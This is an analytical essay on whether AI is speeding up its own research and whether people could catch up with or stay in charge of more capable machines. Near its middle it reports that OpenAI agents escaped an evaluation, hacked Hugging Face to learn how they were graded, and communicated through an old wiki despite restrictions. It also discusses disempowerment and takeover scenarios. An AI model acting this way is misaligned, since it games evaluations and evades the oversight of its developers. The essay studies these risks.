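Suppose a research project takes ten days. Eight days go to work that AI can make ten times faster, such as writing code, and two go to waiting for an experiment and interpreting the result. AI cuts the eight days to 0.8, so the project takes 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the other two days would limit the speedup to fivefold, as in Thorstad's bottleneck example. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*,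 because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

When coding takes less effort, researchers can also spend their time differently, writing programs they would previously have thought not worthwhile. Eight times as much code therefore doesn't mean that coding is eight times as fast. In a July note, METR (2026) modelled this to estimate the effect on each researcher's productivity. In the simplest version of the model, each researcher becomes 8ˢ times as productive, where s is the share of research time that coding took before AI. That is about 2.8 times if coding took half the time and 1.7 times if it took a quarter. These figures change little if coding is a better or worse substitute for other research work than the simplest version assumes. But the model assumes that every line of code is equally useful, and Claude may well write more lines than a person would to do the same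 job.

Researchers' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Staff had reported half that for an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

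In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. That result is too old to describe current AI, and METR has struggled to update it because many programmers now refuse to take part if they have to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Those who still take part probably benefit less from AI. In a METR survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

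### Research that AI leads

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, with people supervising. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the models' consistent errors could affect the ratings. A large share also might not include the most important work, since a company could hand over most of its research tasks and still have people make nearly all the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

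The index can't be converted into a research speedup either. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time and the rest had gone no faster than before, research would have sped up by only 35%. But Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, and some of what it leads might not otherwise have been done. In September, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed someone to intervene. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real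 research tasks as flat.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This spending is an input to research, and it would rise even if most of it went to ideas that failed.

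### Tests by outsiders

Kirgis and colleagues tested the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but the result shows why a measure based on code can overstate how much of research AI can do.

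The Decoder reports that METR found a similar limit on a task with a clear score, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Their 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models try to improve a version from March 2026 with a budget of up to $10,000, which by the same estimate would have paid for a gain of about 4% from human work. The models made only small contributions.

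*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent of this kind to a robot that can pick only the apples within its reach. AI may find all the easy improvements quickly and then add little until a better model can find harder ones. Volunteers had already made the easy improvements to the speedrun, so that test was unusually hard. A laboratory that has just changed its methods has many easy improvements left, so AI might help it much more. The comparison also suggests that a burst of progress soon after a company adopts AI agents is a poor guide to its progress in later years.

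### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August to October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, staff numbers and algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

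METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released.

The result depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

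Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal, saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies accelerate. METR does not accept payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

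Anthropic's statements changed quickly during these months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

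On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the doubling threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this second statement on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The statement to investors is therefore partly a forecast, and it adds less to METR's evidence than it may seem to.

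### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

More computers, more staff or a better training method can let a company improve its models faster without any help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the current speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that share means AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

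Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power that trains the final models. He uses an equation in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

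Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much research labour if research computing stayed fixed, but only twice as much if research computing also doubled.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. If a company buys more computers because AI has made its researchers more productive, the extra computers are an indirect effect of AI. They still matter for predicting what comes next, because adding computers takes longer than adding software.

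In comments on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025 may be the same step OpenAI took a year earlier, with much less help from AI than other explanations require. He notes that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores later sped up by a similar amount, and nobody had credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup.

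This is a serious alternative for late 2025, and METR's view of that period is consistent with it. It is harder to test for 2026, when the main evidence comes from models that outsiders have not seen. A one-off change in training should produce a new, steady rate of improvement, while growing help from AI should make the rate keep rising. One year of scores is not enough to distinguish between them with much confidence.

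### Progress across the industry

If AI were making every company's research much faster, the best score on Epoch's index should have risen faster in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. From GPT-5 to Astra, the best score rose by about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the trend. If Astra had scored two points lower, the rate would have been 14.

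Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models. Public data up to September show one acceleration, around 2024, and no clear second one.

This doesn't contradict METR's findings. Anthropic was behind OpenAI for part of this period, so it could speed up a great deal before affecting the industry's best score. Epoch's index also covers mainly publicly available models, and any effect of AI on research would appear first in models not yet released. If the effect is large, Epoch's trend should steepen as those models come out.

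### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up research a great deal without causing an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI alone makes progress speed up, with no growth in human labour or computing power. The condition in their model is a product of three responses:

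1. how much algorithmic efficiency improves in response to more research effort
2. how much better AI increases research effort
3. how much greater efficiency improves AI

As with Eth and Davidson's r, progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for the product to exceed 1, each additional point on Epoch's index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The index is rising by 14 points a year, so 9% a point would make research about 3.3 times as productive each year, while 15% would make it about 7 times as productive.

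Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still have a large effect. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of about 0.6, so an improvement of one unit leads to another 0.6, then 0.36 and so on, for a total of 2.5. Once these effects had accumulated, progress would be about 2.5 times as fast as without the feedback. That pace would last only while people and new computers kept supplying improvements from outside the loop. METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace is therefore compatible with feedback that is too weak to sustain itself.

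The 9% is a rough estimate that depends on the kind of self-reports METR distrusts. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising recently. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better estimates would need data that companies mostly keep private, such as how much they spend on running AI for their own research. The lead author works at METR, so this model is not fully independent of the assessment of Anthropic.

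### The September warning and its critics

In September 2026, more than twenty researchers warned that progress in AI could become uncontrollable within a few years. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months.

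The date is plausible if the trend in time horizons continues. Five doublings from METR's estimate of 16 hours in spring 2026 would give 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. AI would reach that around the end of 2027 if the time horizon doubles every four months, or in early 2029 if it doubles every seven. However, time horizons cover only well-defined tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at the less defined parts of research, such as judging whether a result was worth having.

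In a 2018 essay for the European Parliament, the computer scientist Peter Bentley argued that testing time may grow very quickly as AI becomes more intelligent, and could eventually limit how intelligent it gets. The code review backlog at Anthropic is a mild case of this. METR, however, saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this assessment and revised it several times as it saw more data.

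Other sceptics point to AI's lack of autonomy. A paper from December 2025 found no case of sustained self-improvement without people. METR's later evidence is largely consistent with that finding, though it also supports the warning about speed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw signs that this could change soon. For now, the faster pace comes from people using AI, so it does not show that AI could keep improving without them.

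The speed-up may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some parts of the research process until the other parts hold the process back or the improved parts reach their limits. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. During a spurt, every measure of speed would look the same as it would at the start of a lasting acceleration.

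All these measures compare new models with older ones, or researchers who use AI with researchers who don't. None of them measures how far AI is ahead of people or what people could do to catch up. If AI progresses at twice its previous pace for a year, it ends up one year ahead of its old schedule. It could then match human capability a year earlier, but it would eventually have gained the same lead over people at the old pace, and it could lose that lead in the same ways.

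## Whether people can catch up or stay in charge

Capability, authority and economic worth are separate, so people could lose one and keep another. If machines become more capable than people, people might still catch up by using the machines as tools, changing their own brains or moving their minds onto computers. They might also stay in charge without catching up, as ministers direct engineers who know far more than they do. And they might still earn a living even if machines could do all their work better.

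### People with AI as the standard of comparison

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will keep up with AI because they will use it. They accept that AI may go on becoming more capable indefinitely. But they think the important measure is power, the ability to modify one's environment, and that people get their power from technology. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. Since AI is one more technology, they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

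In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concede that a chess player can hardly do better than copy a program's moves, but they attribute this to the program's speed and expect few real-world tasks to be similar. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and keep control of the rest. In many other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the error that remains because the outcome depends partly on chance.

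*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, objects that the comparison is true by definition because it credits people with every improvement in AI. It also disputes that speed is what matters, citing the task of predicting protein structures, where it puts human accuracy at about 40% and AlphaFold's at about 90%. The 40% figure is for expert teams using earlier software, so Narayanan and Kapoor could call AlphaFold a better tool. But a biologist who uses AlphaFold now adds little to the accuracy of its predictions.

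The objection seems right. The obsolescence test avoids this problem because it is based on what people add, and the team experiments suggest that people add less as AI improves.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best human forecasters still outperformed language models on its ForecastBench test, and extrapolated that models would match them around late 2026.

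Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests that use donations, because people often give to charity willingly. The result therefore counts against the idea that people are near the limit of persuasion in general, but it doesn't settle the narrower prediction.

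*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that the irreducible error can shrink as data and training improve, and that AI may help human forecasters too. This makes the prediction about forecasting harder to test. If AI opened a gap, people might close it by adopting AI's methods, and nobody could say in advance how long to wait for them to catch up.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* takes the opposite view. It expects that within two to ten years, a loop of self-improvement will produce models so capable that such limits no longer matter. The *Guide* answers that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. This is a good reason to expect AI to change society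 slowly, but slow adoption doesn't make people more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. *At a glance*, their list of their essays, includes one from June 2026 titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

### Embryo selection

Human biology could also change. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise a child's intelligence by choosing among embryos. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads each embryo's DNA and implants the embryo with the highest predicted score on intelligence tests. The expected gain is

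e(n) × s,

where s is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted scores, and e(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos typically lies above their average. Shulman and Bostrom set s at 7.5 IQ points, which assumes that geneticists have found nearly all the relevant variants.

| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
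| 1,000 | 24.3 |

Using a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, and most couples get fewer than ten usable ones. Existing predictions are also much weaker than the table assumes. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) puts the realistic gain at about 2.5 points. The company Heliospect later claimed more than six points, according to *US startup charging couples to 'screen embryos for IQ'* (The Guardian, 2024). That is possible in principle, since a score that explains 16% of the variation in IQ across the population would give an s of about 4.2 and a gain of 6.5 points from ten embryos. But the children are too young for anyone to check the claim.

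Even a gain of 11.5 IQ points would take an average child only to about the 78th percentile of people today. The delay is a greater drawback, because a child from an embryo that parents choose now will turn 25 in about 2052, while AI developers release new models every few months. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos for five generations could raise IQ by up to 65 points, but with ordinary reproduction that would take more than a century.

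Scientists could shorten the wait by growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells and selecting embryos over several generations in the laboratory, but nobody can do this safely in humans yet. In 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University made 82 eggs from human skin cells. About 9% developed for six days after fertilisation, and the resulting embryos had chromosome errors. Selection could therefore help people catch up only if AI stopped improving for decades.

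### Brain implants

Adults could gain abilities sooner from devices in their brains. Current implants record neural activity, and software translates it into words or cursor movements. Card and colleagues (2025) followed a man with motor neurone disease who used one at home and communicated at about 56 words a minute. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second when selecting targets on a screen. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

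These rates are remarkable for people who can't move or speak clearly, but healthy people already match or exceed them. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries about one bit because English is predictable. By the same calculation, the man in Card's study produced 4.7 bits a second, and ordinary speech at 160 words a minute produces about 13 bits a second. A language model that writes 75 words a second produces about 375 bits a second, and its owner can run thousands of copies.

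Zheng and Meister found similar rates for memory contests, video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, although the senses take in roughly a billion bits a second. They concluded that the brain's own processing is the bottleneck, so a faster connection to a computer would not make a person think faster. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025) replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does without conscious thought, such as continuously adjusting the muscles. That is a fair criticism of the estimate as a measure of the whole brain, but it matters less here because a person doing research alongside an AI would contribute deliberate choices.

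Implants might instead improve how the brain processes information. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the memory areas of epilepsy patients with patterns based on the patients' own brain activity, and their recall improved by roughly 35%. This shows that a device can strengthen a mental ability, at least in people whose memory may already be impaired. A device that let a healthy person compete with AI would have to do far more.

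### Whole-brain emulation

A more radical way to catch up would be to copy a person's brain into software. Researchers would have to scan the brain in enough detail, work out how each part behaves and run the resulting model on a computer. The emulated person could then have several of AI's digital advantages, such as being able to be copied and to run faster.

In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2024, Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. The size of the largest complete map has doubled about every 4.3 years, and at that pace a human map would take about another 80 years. Two maps are a weak basis for a trend, though, and AI could speed up the work considerably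 because much of it is image analysis. Storage would be another obstacle, since images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex fill 1.4 million gigabytes and a brain has more than a million cubic millimetres.

A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what neurons do. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simple simulation from the fly's wiring and used it to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Many of the predictions held up in experiments, but the simulated fly could not learn. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence might not be able to upload human brains.

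Whether brain emulation would let people catch up depends partly on whether we regard an emulation with someone's memories and character as that person. If we do, some people could catch up by being emulated, while everyone with a biological brain would remain behind. Chalmers's definitions would probably class the emulation as artificial. An emulation might also do worse than an AI designed without copying a brain. If it took superintelligent machines to develop emulation, people would need help from those machines, or from whoever controlled them, to catch up this way.

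### What human work would be worth

People who never catch up could still have useful work, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 analyses or 10 interviews, while a person can do one analysis or one interview. The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up ten analyses for every interview, whereas a person gives up only one. If 10 hours of AI time and 100 hours of human time are each split equally between the two tasks, they produce 550 analyses and 100 interviews. If the AI does only analyses and people do only interviews, they produce 1,000 analyses and the same 100 interviews.

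This shows that people would have work, but not how much they would earn. Each interview a person conducts saves a tenth of an hour of AI time. If AI time costs $20 an hour, an employer who could use either would pay a person at most $2 per interview.

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what happens when computing power grows without limit and machines can do all work at some finite computing cost. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more and more of as it grows, from supplementary work, which it can keep at a fixed amount. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality may be supplementary. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

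A × (Q + kH),

where Q is computing power, H is human work, k is the computing power that a unit of human work saves, and A is the output from a unit of computing power.

Suppose every report in the example needs ten analyses and one interview. Then A is 5 and k is 0.1. The table shows the output from 100 hours of human work as AI time increases.

| Hours of AI time | Reports produced | Total wages, in reports | People's share of income |
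|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 100% |
| 100 | 550 | 50 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 5,050 | 50 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,050 | 50 | 0.001% |

With 1,000 hours of AI time, an AI that did only analyses could produce 100,000 of them, but if people did only 100 interviews, output would still be limited to 100 reports. Having the AI do most of the interviews too would produce far more reports. So comparative advantage does not keep the tasks separate when one side becomes much larger than the other. People stay employed, but an hour of their work is worth only the AI time it saves.

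People in the example earn over five times as much as before AI, even though their share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages do not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce. The proof assumes competitive markets, and it fails if people and machines compete for something scarce, such as land. Restrepo replies that wages plus income from land would still rise, but workers who own no land could still be worse off.

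Total wages can also rise while some people lose badly. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, workers move gradually to the tasks that remain. If computing is plentiful and better algorithms arrive suddenly, Restrepo's model predicts a sharp drop in pay when AI takes over the last task a group of workers can do.

Falling computing costs do not necessarily make this worse. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, an AI that replaces a worker for $100 an hour today would cost about two cents an hour in six years. But if AI became four times as productive at both tasks in the example, reports would get cheaper too, and an hour of human work would still buy half a report. People would suffer if the things they needed most, such as housing, did not also get cheaper.

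Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes rigorous analysis possible. The definition also means he assumes parity instead of arguing for it. His most doubtful assumption may be that enough computing power can always make up for the absence of a person. A superhuman AI therapist might satisfy most patients, but chess fans still watch Carlsen even though free programs play far better. If people always spent a tenth of their income on work they wanted a human to do, labour's share could not fall below a tenth. *AI is Not Normal Technology* doubts that such tastes will last, and points out that people spend at least 20 times as much on films and television as on theatre.

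### Whether authority follows capability

Less capable people can direct more capable ones. Shareholders who know no engineering appoint the managers of engineering companies, and voters can dismiss a government full of experts. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people would probably not keep this kind of authority over machines:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
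2. Competition pushes each organisation to replace people with AI wherever AI is cheaper or better.
3. As organisations come to need people less, people lose ways of influencing them, such as strikes and tax revolts.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that AI largely runs could lobby for laws that suit them, and AI could change the culture that shapes what people want.
5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

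This could happen without any AI seizing power or disobeying its owner. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the outcome to that in countries with large oil revenues, where governments can neglect their people because they hardly need to tax them. The comparison supports the third step, but not every oil state neglects its people. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may make a large difference.

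In a comment on Kulveit's paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose power this way if AI systems reliably did what their users intended, because people could ask the systems how to protect their interests and have them act on the answer. This is a strong reply to the idea that people would not notice what was happening. It is a weaker reply to the argument that competition would drive the change, because a company might know that replacing its staff weakened everyone's position and still lose to its rivals if it kept them.

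Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, dispute the last step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, from disempowerment to permanent disempowerment. They count disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence over civilisation's course and every realistic way of regaining it. Delegating decisions to AI does not meet that definition, because people may keep the right to overrule a system, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why each of these might weaken, but not why all of them must fail permanently.

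Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can stay in control without approving each decision an AI makes. They agree that requiring approval for everything wouldn't work, because people would either approve decisions without checking them or lose business to less careful competitors. Their essay recommends methods from other branches of engineering, such as regular audits, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions and limiting an AI's access to what its task requires. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying and overseeing what AI does, and they expect markets to favour companies that control their AI well. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, became the leader, while its less careful competitors Cruise and Uber gave up. The essay leaves out military AI, a serious omission because authority ultimately depends on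 who can use force.

Events in 2026 make control look harder than the *Guide* suggested when it said that controlling AI without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. People then contained the agents, so they had not lost authority over them, but a week was a long time for OpenAI not to know what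 its own agents had done.

### Bans, shortages and disasters

People could also prevent or end a machine lead by stopping the machines. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had rejected a "handover" of society to AI. It also reported that US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

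*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model and have inspectors monitor large groups of AI chips. A cap alone would weaken as algorithms improved. If they continued to become three times as efficient each year, the same computing power would achieve 243 times as much after five years. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, but compliance with those restrictions is much harder to verify. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a large secret programme for nearly twenty years. Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories because they use so much electricity, but researchers can work on algorithms almost anywhere.

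A ban would work best before machines had a lead. Afterwards, governments would have to give up systems that their hospitals, companies and armies might depend on, and each would worry that the others were keeping theirs. They would also have to find every copy of models that developers had already released to the public.

A collapse in chip production would take effect more slowly. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, so a war could stop production for years. The chips already in use would keep running. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on a system of 16,384 chips. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year, and half in a little over seven years. Many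 faults are temporary, so the real loss would probably be slower, and a 10% yearly gain in efficiency would offset even a 9% loss. A shortage could therefore stop AI from growing without putting people back in the lead.

A disaster that destroyed power grids and factories would end the lead much faster. At present it would hurt AI more than people, because some people could survive by farming, while computers could not run without electricity and spare parts. But the survivors might eventually rebuild the machines, so the reversal could be temporary as well. The balance would change if machines ran their own mines, power stations and chip factories. Other disasters, such as a pandemic, could kill most of humanity and leave computers intact.

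### Whether an order could last for good

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could make a political order last far longer than any in history. Past regimes ended because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, officials rebelled or foreign armies invaded. AI systems don't age, and their designers could give every AI official and soldier the same goals. If one power or alliance had no serious rivals, they think its institutions could pursue fixed goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

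The strongest part of the argument concerns digital storage. Suppose three computers store the same goals, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a particular bit in a year. Every year, they reset each bit to the value that most of them hold. A bit is then lost only if at least two copies of it are corrupted in the same year, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. With five copies, the probability is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. More copies reduce the risk further, but all of this assumes that the copies fail independently.

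It is less certain that the systems would keep applying the goals in the same way. Judges, for example, can change what a constitution means without changing its text. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping copies of the original AI systems, or emulations of the founders, so that later systems can consult them about new situations.

Identical systems also share the same weaknesses. Sienicki and Sienicki note that essential institutions that rely on the same models may fail together. An order made up of millions of copies of one system might have a hidden flaw like KataGo's. The copies could repair flaws as they found them, but only if the first serious flaw did not bring down the whole order.

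Even a small constant risk of disaster would eventually end any lead, so for a lead to be permanent, the risk must also keep shrinking. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the chance of never losing the lead is about 82%. Spreading to other planets, removing rivals and repairing weaknesses could all reduce the risk. No past institution has kept reducing its risk for more than a few centuries, but none could copy its officials or store its goals without error.

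If AI systems had the fixed goal of obeying an elected human government, people could stay in charge of machines far more capable than themselves. If the systems also enforced a limit on the capability of all machines, people might have time to catch up through slower methods such as embryo selection.

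## What researchers and forecasters expect

Several groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters what they expect from AI. Most of the questions are about when machines will match people, and only a few are about how far and how quickly machines would then surpass them.

### After machines can do every task

AI Impacts has run the longest series of such surveys, with editions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its questions are about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That standard is well beyond parity, so the questions about later years concern how far the gap between machines and humans widens.

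AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording. Each researcher answered one of three questions:

- Assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, how likely are machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and within thirty?
- On the same assumption, how likely is a dramatic increase in the rate of technological improvement, such as a tenfold one, within two years and within thirty?
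- How likely is the intelligence-explosion argument to be broadly correct? In the version that researchers read, AI does nearly all research and development, and within five years the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared the first three editions. The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. The table gives the median answers and, in brackets, the number of people who answered.

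| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vastly better machines within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| Vastly better machines within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| Much faster progress within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Much faster progress within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

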